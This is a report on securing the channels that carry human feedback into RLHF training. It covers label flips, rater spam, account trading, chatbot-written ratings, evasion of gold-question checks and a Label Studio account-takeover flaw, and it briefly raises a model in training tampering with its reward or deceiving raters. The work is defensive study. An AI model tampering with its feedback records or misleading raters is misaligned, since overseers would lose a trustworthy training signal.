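# Securing the physical and software channels that carry human feedback to AI models

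## What the feedback channel is and what can go wrong in it

Companies build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and turn down some requests. Much of this later work, called post-training, relies on people's opinions of what the model writes. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and the company trains the model to produce the kind they rate highly. The people who judge, rank or correct outputs are called raters or annotators, and many of them work for pay through an outside data company.

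The feedback channel is everything a human judgement passes through between the rater's decision and the training update that uses it. This includes a web page, a computer, one or more companies' servers, a series of files and a good deal of software. The model is trained on the final record, even if that record differs from what the rater decided.

### The path of one judgement

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to write better summaries. Its engineers pick a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, and have the model generate two responses. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. At this point the engineers can read and change everything, and the model has written most of the text the rater will see.

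The prompt and responses then travel to whoever runs the rating task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, described this link in unusual detail. OpenAI's software sent each text with four candidate continuations or summaries to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and got back a number from 0 to 3 giving the position of the one the rater had picked. Training used only this number from the rater's judgement. Staff at both companies with access to the connection could read what passed over it, and anyone able to write to it could have changed the number.

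The rater sees the responses on a web page. Whoever maintains the page controls the order of the responses and what each button records, and software on the rater's machine may also be able to read or alter the page. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language report on people who train AI for a living, describes a worker who had to install monitoring software before starting at the data company Mercor. Such software lets one more party see the work.

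The rater then decides and clicks. Nobody else can observe the decision, and raters mostly don't notice when a system gets their choice wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and many went on to justify a choice they had never made. The page showed no side-by-side comparison and no A or B label, which made the swap easy to miss, but a confirmation screen of that sort is still a weak safeguard.

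A server logs the rater's click, usually as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and the rater's choice between them. Detail is often lost before training. For example, Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes that the training signal kept only which side of the middle the rater had picked. Database administrators, and anyone who obtains their credentials, can read and rewrite these logs.

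If a vendor (the outside data company) collected the judgement, its own reviewers usually handle it next. The worker in 科技迷M's account knew that others would review her tasks, but managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. The vendor then exports the records. According to Lambert, a smaller contract of around $500,000 might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches than the late ones. Until delivery, the vendor's reviewers, project managers and engineers can change a record without the laboratory seeing the earlier version, unless the two companies have arranged otherwise.

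The laboratory filters the feedback it receives, which is a legitimate way to change a dataset and can remove a lot at once. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project that collected human judgements about privacy, an AI model flagged raters' weak explanations, people reviewed the raters with many flags, and the researchers deleted everything a confirmed poor rater had submitted. Filtering can also come too late. Ziegler and colleagues trained some models while judgements were still arriving, and found that by the time Scale had identified a poor rater, the system might already have used some of that person's work. The people who write the filtering rules, and the engineers who can edit the dataset or the training code, are the last humans who can change how a judgement affects the model.

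### From clicks to weights

In classic RLHF the laboratory next trains a reward model, a second model that learns from preference pairs to predict how people would score an output. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is chosen over B is one half. That probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

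Suppose raters compare the same two responses 100 times, preferring A 80 times and B 20 times. The best fit sets the probability that a rater prefers A at 0.8, so the gap r_A − r_B equals ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. If some of the 80 votes for A are logged as votes for B, the fitted value of r_A − r_B falls.

| Votes for A recorded as votes for B | Recorded split | Fitted gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
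| 0 | 80 to 20 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| 10 | 70 to 30 | ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 |
| 30 | 50 to 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41 |

Ten wrong records remove more than a third of the gap, yet A still comes out ahead, and it stays ahead until the thirtieth. A quality check that looks only at which response scores higher would therefore report no problem through most of the decline. Real reward models behave similarly: when Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a public dataset at random, the trained model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. (Real datasets often hold just one judgement per pair. The reward model pools evidence across similar pairs, so the votes in the example stand for a pattern spread over many prompts.)

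The laboratory then uses the reward model to train the language model itself. For each response y to a prompt x, Ziegler and colleagues computed

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives the response and π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β sets its strength. Without it, training tends to find odd text that the reward model happens to score well. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that responses with high R become more likely. That adjustment is the training update, and the channel ends there.

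Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes it as a rewriting of the reward model, and the algebra is short. The model that maximises R gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, that term cancels, leaving

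P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/ρ(A)] − β log[π(B)/ρ(B)])

A laboratory can use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the language model on raters' preferences without a separate reward model. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but engineers lose the chance to test a reward model's scores before the language model learns from them. A reversed label therefore immediately pushes the language model towards the response that the rater rejected.

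### Four security properties

Computer security has established names for the ways data can go wrong. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI data, written jointly with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies. It treats data security as protection against unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification and destruction. The guidance lists RLHF data among the datasets that organisations should sign digitally, and it applies the same standard to user feedback as to other training data. For feedback, security consists of four properties.

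Integrity means that nobody has made an unauthorised change to a record since the rater entered it. The simplest breach is a label flip, which switches the response recorded as preferred. Authenticity means that the record comes from the person it names. A record can have integrity without authenticity, as when someone logs in with a stolen password and votes, and nobody alters the votes afterwards.

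Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the prompts, responses, instructions and raters' names. A leak doesn't change any judgements by itself, but it can make later tampering easier. For example, vendors often check raters' work by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers. A rater who had the list of gold questions could answer those correctly and the rest however they liked.

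Availability means feedback arrives complete and on time. In Ziegler and colleagues' runs with live judgements, training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Selective loss is worse than delay. In the 80-to-20 example, deleting 60 of the votes for A leaves a 20-to-20 split and a gap of zero, even though every remaining record is exactly what a rater entered.

### What counts as channel corruption

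Channel corruption is a breach of integrity or authenticity anywhere between the rater's decision and the training update, including the unauthorised removal of records. This definition is much narrower than the one in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which counts a reward as corrupt whenever the reward a system observes differs from the true one, whatever the reason. That includes broken sensors, deceived supervisors and goals that the designers specified badly. The wider definition suits a theory of learning but is too broad for security, because measures such as signing a file cannot correct a badly specified goal.

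Random error falls outside the narrow definition because when a tired rater presses the wrong button, the record still matches what the rater entered. Random mistakes also do less damage than aimed ones. If ten records out of 100 flip at random, about eight votes move from A to B and two move from B to A, for a split of 74 to 26 and a gap of 1.05. If all ten flips hit votes for A, the gap falls to 0.85. Erasing the preference would take 50 random flips but only 30 aimed ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use a similar separation in their training method, modeling what a person intended in one stage and the chance that some external factor flipped the label in another.

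Honest disagreement among raters is also distinct from tampering, and it is common. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with Scale's raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise from ambiguity, where several answers suit different users, and from drift, where a rater's standards change over time. Some judgements may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot because the task requires one. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A perfectly secure channel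 would still deliver these doubtful judgements intact. Disagreement also makes tampering harder to detect, since a rater who departs from the consensus half the time looks ordinary.

A badly chosen objective is a failure in the instructions given to raters, and it can occur even when the channel carries their judgements accurately, as it did in the 2019 summary experiments. The raters were told to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but they were not told to penalise copying. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

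The most debatable exclusion is the case of a rater who believes a misleading answer. If a model writes a confident falsehood, the rater prefers it and the system records that preference correctly, the feedback still has integrity and authenticity. Everitt and colleagues list both the deceived supervisor and the hijacked transmission channel, and the harm may be identical from the laboratory's point of view. The remedies differ, however, because better access control would stop a hijacking but wouldn't help a rater who lacks the time or knowledge to spot the falsehood.

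Nobody can distinguish these cases using the votes alone. A recorded split of 70 to 30 could come from an honest population that splits 70 to 30, or from one that splits 80 to 20 after ten votes are flipped. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any world with a certain true reward and pattern of corruption, they construct a mirror world in which the true reward is reversed and the corruption is adjusted so that a learner observes exactly the same thing. Any strategy that does well in one world therefore does badly in the other. If every pattern of corruption is possible, the worst-case loss of any learning strategy is at least half that of the worst strategy. Their positive results all assume a limit on how much of the data can be corrupt, which may include a set known to be clean. For human feedback, the nearest equivalent is evidence from outside the votes, such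 as trusted reference answers or a provenance record of who produced a piece of data, when, with what tool, and how it has changed since.

### Two hard cases

A rater receives two responses, pastes both into a chatbot and enters the chatbot's verdict. The login is right and the record matches the click, so a system that checks only accounts and files would accept it. But the record presents the chatbot's verdict as a person's judgement, which is a failure of authenticity and counts as corruption. AI help does not in itself corrupt feedback. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters chose a response and explained their choice before seeing an AI-written comparison of the two, and they could then revise. The researchers had planned this help and knew which judgements it might have influenced. A harder case is a rater who reads a chatbot's opinion, thinks it over and sincerely agrees. This person is more like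 the persuaded rater than one who made no judgement, but no log can show which of the two a rater was. The practical test therefore has to be whether the rules allowed the tool and whether the record discloses its use.

The other case is a software bug that reverses labels without any attacker. Ziegler and colleagues made a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever raters liked least. The bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, which kept the text fluent instead of letting it turn to gibberish. Because raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only that, even in response to innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

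Nobody authorised that reversal, so it was a failure of integrity and falls within the definition, as corruption without an attacker. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre treats unintentional errors separately from malicious changes. That distinction makes sense when an organisation is looking for a culprit, but it helps less with detection, because investigators see the damage before they know the motive. The bug also shows why the channel has to include the training update. It occurred after the judgements were stored, so an auditor could have compared the database with the raters' clicks and found a perfect match. The researchers suggested a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which would let any rater stop the training run.

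### Who might corrupt it

People who tamper with the channel may be insiders or outside attackers. Insiders, such as raters, vendors' employees and engineers at the laboratory, already have legitimate access, and much of what they might do looks like their normal work. An outside attacker has to get access first, for example through a stolen password or a flaw in a website, unless the laboratory learns from votes that any member of the public can cast. The categories blur when an outsider bribes a rater or takes over a rater's account. Both insiders and outsiders can carry out data poisoning, which means deliberately placing or altering training data to change what a model learns.

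The third candidate is the model in training. It already supplies the text that raters read, and a model that runs code and edits files as an agent may be able to reach the systems that score it. In reward tampering, a model influences the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward should measure. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues could illustrate this only with imagined cases, such as a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. A model that rewrites a log of judgements corrupts the channel in the narrow sense, while one that persuades raters with a plausible falsehood leaves the channel intact.

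### Human feedback in 2026, and what laboratories disclose

Post-training now uses several signals besides human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model supplies the preference labels. In domains such as mathematics and programming, software can check an answer against a known solution or run the code. For open-ended work, many developers use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to each response and combines into a score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls preferences and rubrics the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checking is impossible, and describes both RLHF and DPO as standard tools. Reward models are part of the supervision path in most modern language model development, according to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026).

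People are still involved, but many have moved from rating answers to writing the standards for them. 科技迷M reports Mercor's figure of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, and the company plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The move to writing standards probably increases the damage that one corrupted record can do. A flipped preference pair misreports one comparison, while an altered line in a rubric would affect every response that the AI judge scores with it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points to a related drawback of rubrics, their strong dependence on the quality of whatever does the scoring.

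Laboratories do not disclose how much of a current model's training rests on human judgement. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Laboratories used to disclose more. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2022 account of its raters, in which the company said it had not filtered them by agreement and had banned only a few for very poor work.

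*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The companies averaged 31% on data acquisition, which includes the sources of human-made data, the instructions to workers and their conditions. Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. IBM scored 100%, so disclosure is at least feasible. Eight of the 13 describe how they guard their models' weights against theft, but none of the index's 100 indicators covers how a company protects its feedback records from alteration.

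## Who is giving the feedback: identity and conduct of paid raters

A laboratory that buys human feedback usually specifies who should provide it, such as native English speakers or people with physics degrees. The vendor recruits people to match, and the laboratory has to trust that those people did the work. Authenticity at this end of the channel depends on whether the person the vendor vetted is the one entering the feedback, and whether the judgements are their own.

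Feedback from paid raters can go wrong in four ways. A vetted rater may click through tasks without reading them because that pays better. An account holder may sell or lend the account to a stranger. Whoever is doing the task may hand it to a chatbot. And a rater may deliberately enter a wrong answer to change what the model learns. Journalists have documented careless work, the account trade and chatbot use at one large vendor, but have not established how common any of them is. Their reporting mentions sabotage only as a worry.

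### Spam at Scale AI

The vendor is Scale AI, which collected OpenAI's comparisons in 2019. In June 2025 *Inc.* magazine reported on internal Scale documents about Bulba Experts, a programme in which Scale's contractors helped train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the report. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, meaning gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

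The spammers were independent contractors who came in through Remotasks and Outlier, two work platforms that Scale owns. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid because reviewers could not catch everyone. A former Remotasks queue manager, who approved contributors' work, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled that the staff who assigned workers put 800 spammers on one team, which spammed every task.

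Scale's countermeasures were blunt. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, and supervisors were advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT text. Some people Scale had removed came back. Banning a whole country also shuts out its honest workers and gives them a reason to look for an account that appears to belong to someone elsewhere.

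Scale told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place" to remove spam before customers received anything. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the memos show that spam was arriving but not how much of it reached Google. Landymore's suggestion that it might explain some of the errors in Google's AI search summaries is a guess.

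Reviewers can spot spam when it is gibberish, but in a preference pair, a click from someone who read neither response looks the same as one from someone who spent ten minutes on them. The problems that Scale's staff wrote down were therefore probably the easier ones to notice.

Paying raters by the task gives them a reason to hurry. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes Outlier's workers as contractors paid this way. If a comparison pays $3, a rater who spends ten minutes on it carefully earns $18 an hour, and one who clicks after two minutes earns $90. Low rates make the temptation worse. The outsourcing companies that manage this kind of work face accusations of underpayment and wage theft, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*.

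### Accounts that change hands

Outlier pays people according to what is customary in their country, so the same work earns far more on a Canadian account than on a Kenyan one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation, found a market on Facebook and WhatsApp that exploits this difference, with sellers offering accounts at Outlier and similar companies, including CrowdGen and Prolific. Some sold the account outright. In other cases the owner kept it, found someone in a poorer country to do the tasks, and split the pay.

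The reporters tested both arrangements. One posed as a resident of Spain, and a man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in that persona's name. The reporter stopped when Outlier's system asked for photo identification. The man claimed to obtain ten work-ready accounts a day. The reporter then tried to buy an account from another seller. He paid $70 and then another $30, but the seller demanded $50 more and never delivered an account.

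For the second test, a reporter posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. He spoke with six people from Kenya. One said he was already working on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half. Another, who said he was a mathematician, sent images from an Italian account that showed dates and project names. A third complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

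This evidence is enough to establish that the trade exists, but it is a poor guide to the trade's size, because people advertising a service exaggerate and the one attempted purchase was a scam. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the people who do the tasks. The company did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had started banning significantly more people.

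Feedback from a borrowed account may be perfectly good. The man on the Canadian account said that the quality of the work was what counted, and a capable mathematician in Nairobi can judge a proof as well as one in Toronto. But the record of who judged the work is still false, which matters if the laboratory wanted Canadian raters because the prompts concern Canadian law or slang. Borrowed accounts also undermine any method that relies on a rater's history. A vendor that gives more weight to raters with good records is weighting accounts, and several people may share one. AlgorithmWatch notes that in online gig work generally, family members sometimes take turns on one account.

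### Answers from a chatbot

The Scale documents are direct evidence that paid contributors passed off AI output as their own reasoning, often enough that supervisors needed a detection tool. Such tools look for statistical signs of machine writing in a passage of text, so they can check a written explanation but not a bare choice between A and B. A vendor could therefore screen out every AI-written explanation and still not know how many of its preference labels came from a chatbot.

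Chatbot use can also do more damage than carelessness, because raters who consult the same chatbot tend to make the same errors. In the earlier example, 100 raters split 80 to 20 in favour of response A, giving a fitted gap of 1.39 between the two scores. If 30 typical members of that group click at random instead, A receives about 71 votes and the gap falls to 0.90. If those 30 all consult the same chatbot and it favours B, A receives 56 votes and the gap falls to 0.24. If the chatbot favours A, A receives 86 votes and the gap rises to 1.82, so the reward model learns a much stronger preference than people have.

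Random clicks add noise to the feedback, whereas raters who rely on the same chatbot replace some of their own judgments with its outputs. If that chatbot is the model being trained or a closely related one, the model is trained partly on its own judgments.

### Deliberate sabotage

Thirty saboteurs who always voted for B would produce the same 56 to 44 split as the thirty chatbot users. Their records could have both integrity and authenticity and still count as data poisoning.

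The people in the Scale documents and in AlgorithmWatch's conversations wanted money, and none of them mentioned wanting to influence a model. The reporters asked Outlier whether the account trade could let malicious actors reach sensitive material, but the company's general statement about safeguards did not settle the question. The concern is still reasonable, because people who sell accounts to those who want wages could also sell one to someone with another purpose, and that buyer would start with an account that had already passed its checks.

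A saboteur also has a reason to behave well most of the time. A rater who wants to influence one subject can build up a good record by answering everything else honestly, then reverse only the judgements on that subject, whereas a rater who spams every task just hopes to collect some pay before the vendor notices. This difference largely determines which of the usual quality checks work.

### Gold questions

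The standard check on a rater's work is the gold question. Suppose a vendor mixes ten of them into a rater's tasks and requires eight right answers. For a rater who gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

where the three terms are the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten right answers. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349, or about 93%. One who guesses between two options passes with probability 56/1024, or about 5%. The test therefore rejects roughly one good rater in 14 and admits one guesser in 18, which is a decent result for ten questions.

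However, the 5% applies to each account. A guesser who took the test under ten accounts would pass at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰, about 43%. So a competence test depends on an identity check that stops people from retaking it under another name.

Gold questions cannot detect errors confined to items they do not cover. A saboteur might answer everything correctly except comparisons on one subject, which makes up 1% of the tasks. If no gold question covers that subject, the saboteur passes every time. Even if the vendor draws the gold questions at random from the whole workload, the saboteur fails only when three or more of the ten cover that subject, about once in 9,000 tests. A vendor that fears interference with a particular subject has to write gold questions about it.

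Preferences bring a further difficulty because they have no ground truth, a problem that Label Studio, a maker of labelling software, puts first in its guide *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*. A vendor can write a gold question only where one response is plainly better. Label Studio says these comparisons teach a model least because it already handles such cases. The valuable pairs are the close ones, where competent people differ and there is no answer key. A rater can therefore do well on the gold questions by spotting obvious winners, while guessing at everything else.

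### Repeated labelling and agreement

Without an answer key, a vendor can give the same pair to several raters and take the majority. Suppose that one response really is better and that a careful rater finds it 80% of the time. Three votes then give these results:

| Where the three votes come from | Majority is right | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three careful raters working independently | 90% | 52% |
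| Two careful raters and one who guesses | 80% | 34% |
| Two careful raters and one who always picks the worse response | 64% | 4% |
| One careful person using three accounts, who votes the same way each time | 80% | 100% |
| Three people pasting the pair into the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time | 80% | 100% |

If one of three raters is guessing, paying for three votes has no benefit over paying for one. Duplicated votes are also no better than one opinion, but they are a harder problem because they agree perfectly. Repeated labelling assumes that each account belongs to a different person who judges independently. Account sharing and chatbot use can both break that assumption while making the data look cleaner.

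Statisticians have refined the plain percentage of agreement, since two people who toss coins between two options will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two raters, subtracts that luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each choose the left-hand response half the time and agree on 80% of pairs, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If they each choose the left-hand response 90% of the time, the rate expected by chance is 82%, so agreeing on 90% of pairs gives a kappa of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to disagreement, and works with more than two raters and with missing answers.

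Label Studio cites a common rule that a kappa score below roughly 0.6 means the raters understood the task differently. The rule is strict for preferences, and OpenAI's researchers would have failed it in 2019. If chance agreement is 25%, their kappa was about 0.47 with each other, and with Scale's raters it was about 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries. Low scores can come from spam, but also from vague instructions or real differences of opinion.

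High agreement scores can also mislead. Label Studio warns that raters who all favour the longer, more confident or better-formatted response will agree closely without judging quality. It advises buyers to start with a trial batch of 200 to 500 pairs, ask for the rating instructions along with the scores, and look at agreement task by task instead of as one average. The company sells tools for this kind of review, but the advice is sound without them. An average over a whole delivery would hide a saboteur working on 1% of it, while a breakdown by subject and by rater would give an investigator places to check.

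### Identity checks and what workers give up

Statistical checks work better when a vendor knows who is behind each account, which is the main security argument for identity checks. A document check at sign-up establishes little about who is working a month later, especially if the owner passed it and then handed the account over. Vendors therefore repeat the check, often by checking the worker's face. Scale uses a verification company called Persona. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), Scale's privacy policy allows the two companies to collect selfies, images of government identification and audio or video recordings, both at sign-up and periodically afterwards. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Outlier's March 2026 policy also mentions facial measurements and allows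 Scale to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact.

A face check confirms that the right person was present at that moment, but not that they read the responses or that nobody else is operating the computer remotely. It also doesn't stop them from using a chatbot in another window. Scale has a separate tool for that. Popular AI reports that, on projects that require it, the tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs, private notifications and information about third parties. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Its automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single image.

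Workers and researchers have objected to how far this goes. A French report published on 15 October 2026 accused AI companies of taking sensitive information from the European workers who train their models and sharing it with other firms. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026), a Norwegian newspaper article about the report, adds that the workers interviewed for the report often had to hand over biometric data. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a report that accuses Outlier in particular of underpaying its workers, tracking them and passing on their data without consent.

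noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) describes five complaints that the privacy group filed against Scale on 27 October in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The group worked with DiPLab, a research programme on platform labour. It objects to repeated face checks through Persona, to Scale's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data, and to trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook that it says ran while people worked. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" one of its lawyers asked, in a statement that Rijo quotes.

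Scale calls the allegations unfounded and inaccurate. It says it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. No regulator has ruled on the allegations. Scale's claim about consent is weaker than it sounds because, as Popular AI points out, the company's own notice on screen monitoring relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR instead of consent. That legal basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. A worker may refuse the monitoring, but then can't start or continue paid sessions on the projects that require it.

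### How much identification is enough

Scale's stated aims are legitimate. After what happened on the Google programme, a vendor that did not check who its raters were would be negligent, and some of the checks probably protect honest workers, whose pay and reputation suffer when spammers flood a project. But some of the disputed practices help establish who rated a response far more than others. A periodic face check can help show whether an account has changed hands. Outlier's policy gives marketing as the reason for sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks, so advertising trackers do not help identify the rater.

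The trackers may even weaken the channel. According to EconoTimes, the French complaint alleges that an analytics service logged cursor movements and keyboard input. If so, another company could have received parts of what raters typed, possibly including confidential prompts and corrections. Screen captures create a similar risk because each one is another copy of the task that somebody has to protect. The theft of face scans would be worse than the theft of passwords, which workers can change.

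Laboratories can get most of the benefit of attribution without receiving raters' names or photographs. Engineers need only a stable code for each person to compare a rater's work over time or remove everything a bad rater submitted. The vendor can store the record linking codes to people separately from the judgements and open it only for payment or an investigation. But the laboratory then has to trust the vendor's vetting, so it needs the right to audit a sample of raters.

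Vendors could also remove some of the motive for cheating. If they paid the same for a task in every country, a mathematician in Nairobi would have much less reason to use a Canadian account. If they paid for reading time, raters would have less reason to click before they finish reading. Both measures cost money, which may be why vendors more often use face scans. Neither would stop a saboteur who uses a genuine account and passes every face check.

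## Security flaws in annotation interfaces

The annotation interface can corrupt feedback even when the right person judges honestly. The interface is the web page where raters read responses and enter their choices, together with the server software behind it. It has to show raters the responses the laboratory intended, record the choice each rater made, credit that choice to the right account, and limit who can change it later.

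An interface can display or record responses incorrectly even without an attacker. Suppose a page shuffles two responses for each rater, so that a habit of clicking on the left doesn't favour either one, but the log records only "left" or "right". Software that later assumes a fixed order will credit about half the clicks to the wrong response, which erases any preference the raters had from the data. Real labelling tools have had milder bugs. In 2025 Label Studio fixed a bug in its paid edition that made bulk labelling ignore users' filters, so a label meant for a few selected tasks could have been applied to others. In the free edition, data imports could fail silently until March 2026, according to NewReleases' *Helm Chart version*, a copy of the developers' release notes.

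A well-designed page catches some errors while the rater can still correct them. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, then chose the better response and wrote a reason. While testing the page on three groups of five people, the researchers added warnings about contradictions and a minimum length for the reasons. If a reason praises response A but the record shows a vote for B, an investigator later has grounds to suspect the record, although someone who controlled the page could forge both.

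Attackers are more likely to target accounts and permissions, mostly through ordinary web flaws. In cross-site scripting, text that one user submits runs as code in other users' browsers. Broken access control lets users see or do things their accounts shouldn't allow. In privilege escalation, a user gains more permissions than the administrators granted.

### Account takeover in Label Studio

Label Studio's free edition is open-source software that teams install on their own servers. MITRE's *Label Studio vulnerable to full account takeover* (2026), added to a public catalogue of software flaws in January, describes a flaw in the setting that lets users choose their own keyboard shortcuts. The flaw's severity is rated 8.6 out of 10. Someone with an ordinary account could store content in the setting that ran as code in other users' browsers. The code could then obtain the victim's API token,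 a secret string that lets a program act as that user, and take over the account.

An attacker who stole a rater's account could enter judgements under that rater's name. Stealing an administrator's account would be worse, since it could let the attacker rewrite other people's labels or copy the prompts. The attacker would need a login to start with, but logins to a labelling platform are easy to get, because every rater has one and some people sell theirs.

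The free edition also does little to limit what a user can change. Label Studio reserves role-based access, project membership, annotation history and activity logs for paying customers. Any user of the free edition can therefore see every project, and a team has few records to consult if a label looks wrong. A laboratory that gave outside raters accounts on the free edition would have this problem even if every known flaw were fixed. According to *User roles and permissions* from HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio, annotators in the top paid edition can only label tasks assigned to them, while reviewers can also update other people's annotations. These restrictions can still fail, and a fault fixed in the paid edition in 2025 had let reviewers submit reviews on projects they didn't belong to.

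Vulnerability databases disagree on whether the account-takeover flaw has a fix. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-2287* recommends updating to a version later than 1.22.0, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-22033* (2026) still listed no available solution in May. Snyk's *label-studio@1.23.0 vulnerabilities* listed every version as vulnerable in mid-March, with a fix written but not yet published. As late as July, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1502* (2026) listed 1.22.0 as the last affected version without naming a fixed one.

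The developers fixed the shortcuts problem in version 1.23.0. MITRE's entry links to code change 9084, which the release notes copied by NewReleases list as the fix. Label Studio's announcement of 1.23, which its *Release notes* date to 13 March 2026, also mentions the fix. The databases that show no fix are probably out of date, but a team that relies on one of them could conclude that upgrading won't help.

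The release containing the fix came 60 days after disclosure. The fix was already in the development code when MITRE's entry appeared, but anyone running the ordinary release remained exposed to a publicly known flaw for those two months. The databases list every earlier version as vulnerable, but the flaw was probably recent, because Label Studio introduced custom shortcuts only in version 1.21, in September 2025.

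No misuse is publicly known. Within half an hour of the entry's publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted that a demonstration of the attack existed and listed no active exploitation. This is fairly weak reassurance, because the assessment came so early and because a team on the free edition, which has no activity log, might never notice that someone had used a colleague's account.

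Label Studio had dealt with this kind of flaw before. In early 2024, its developers improved how both the free and paid editions clean web code, to prevent code injection. The problem came back about a year and a half later, when they added a setting that stored users' text. Any feature that displays text a user typed can reintroduce it.

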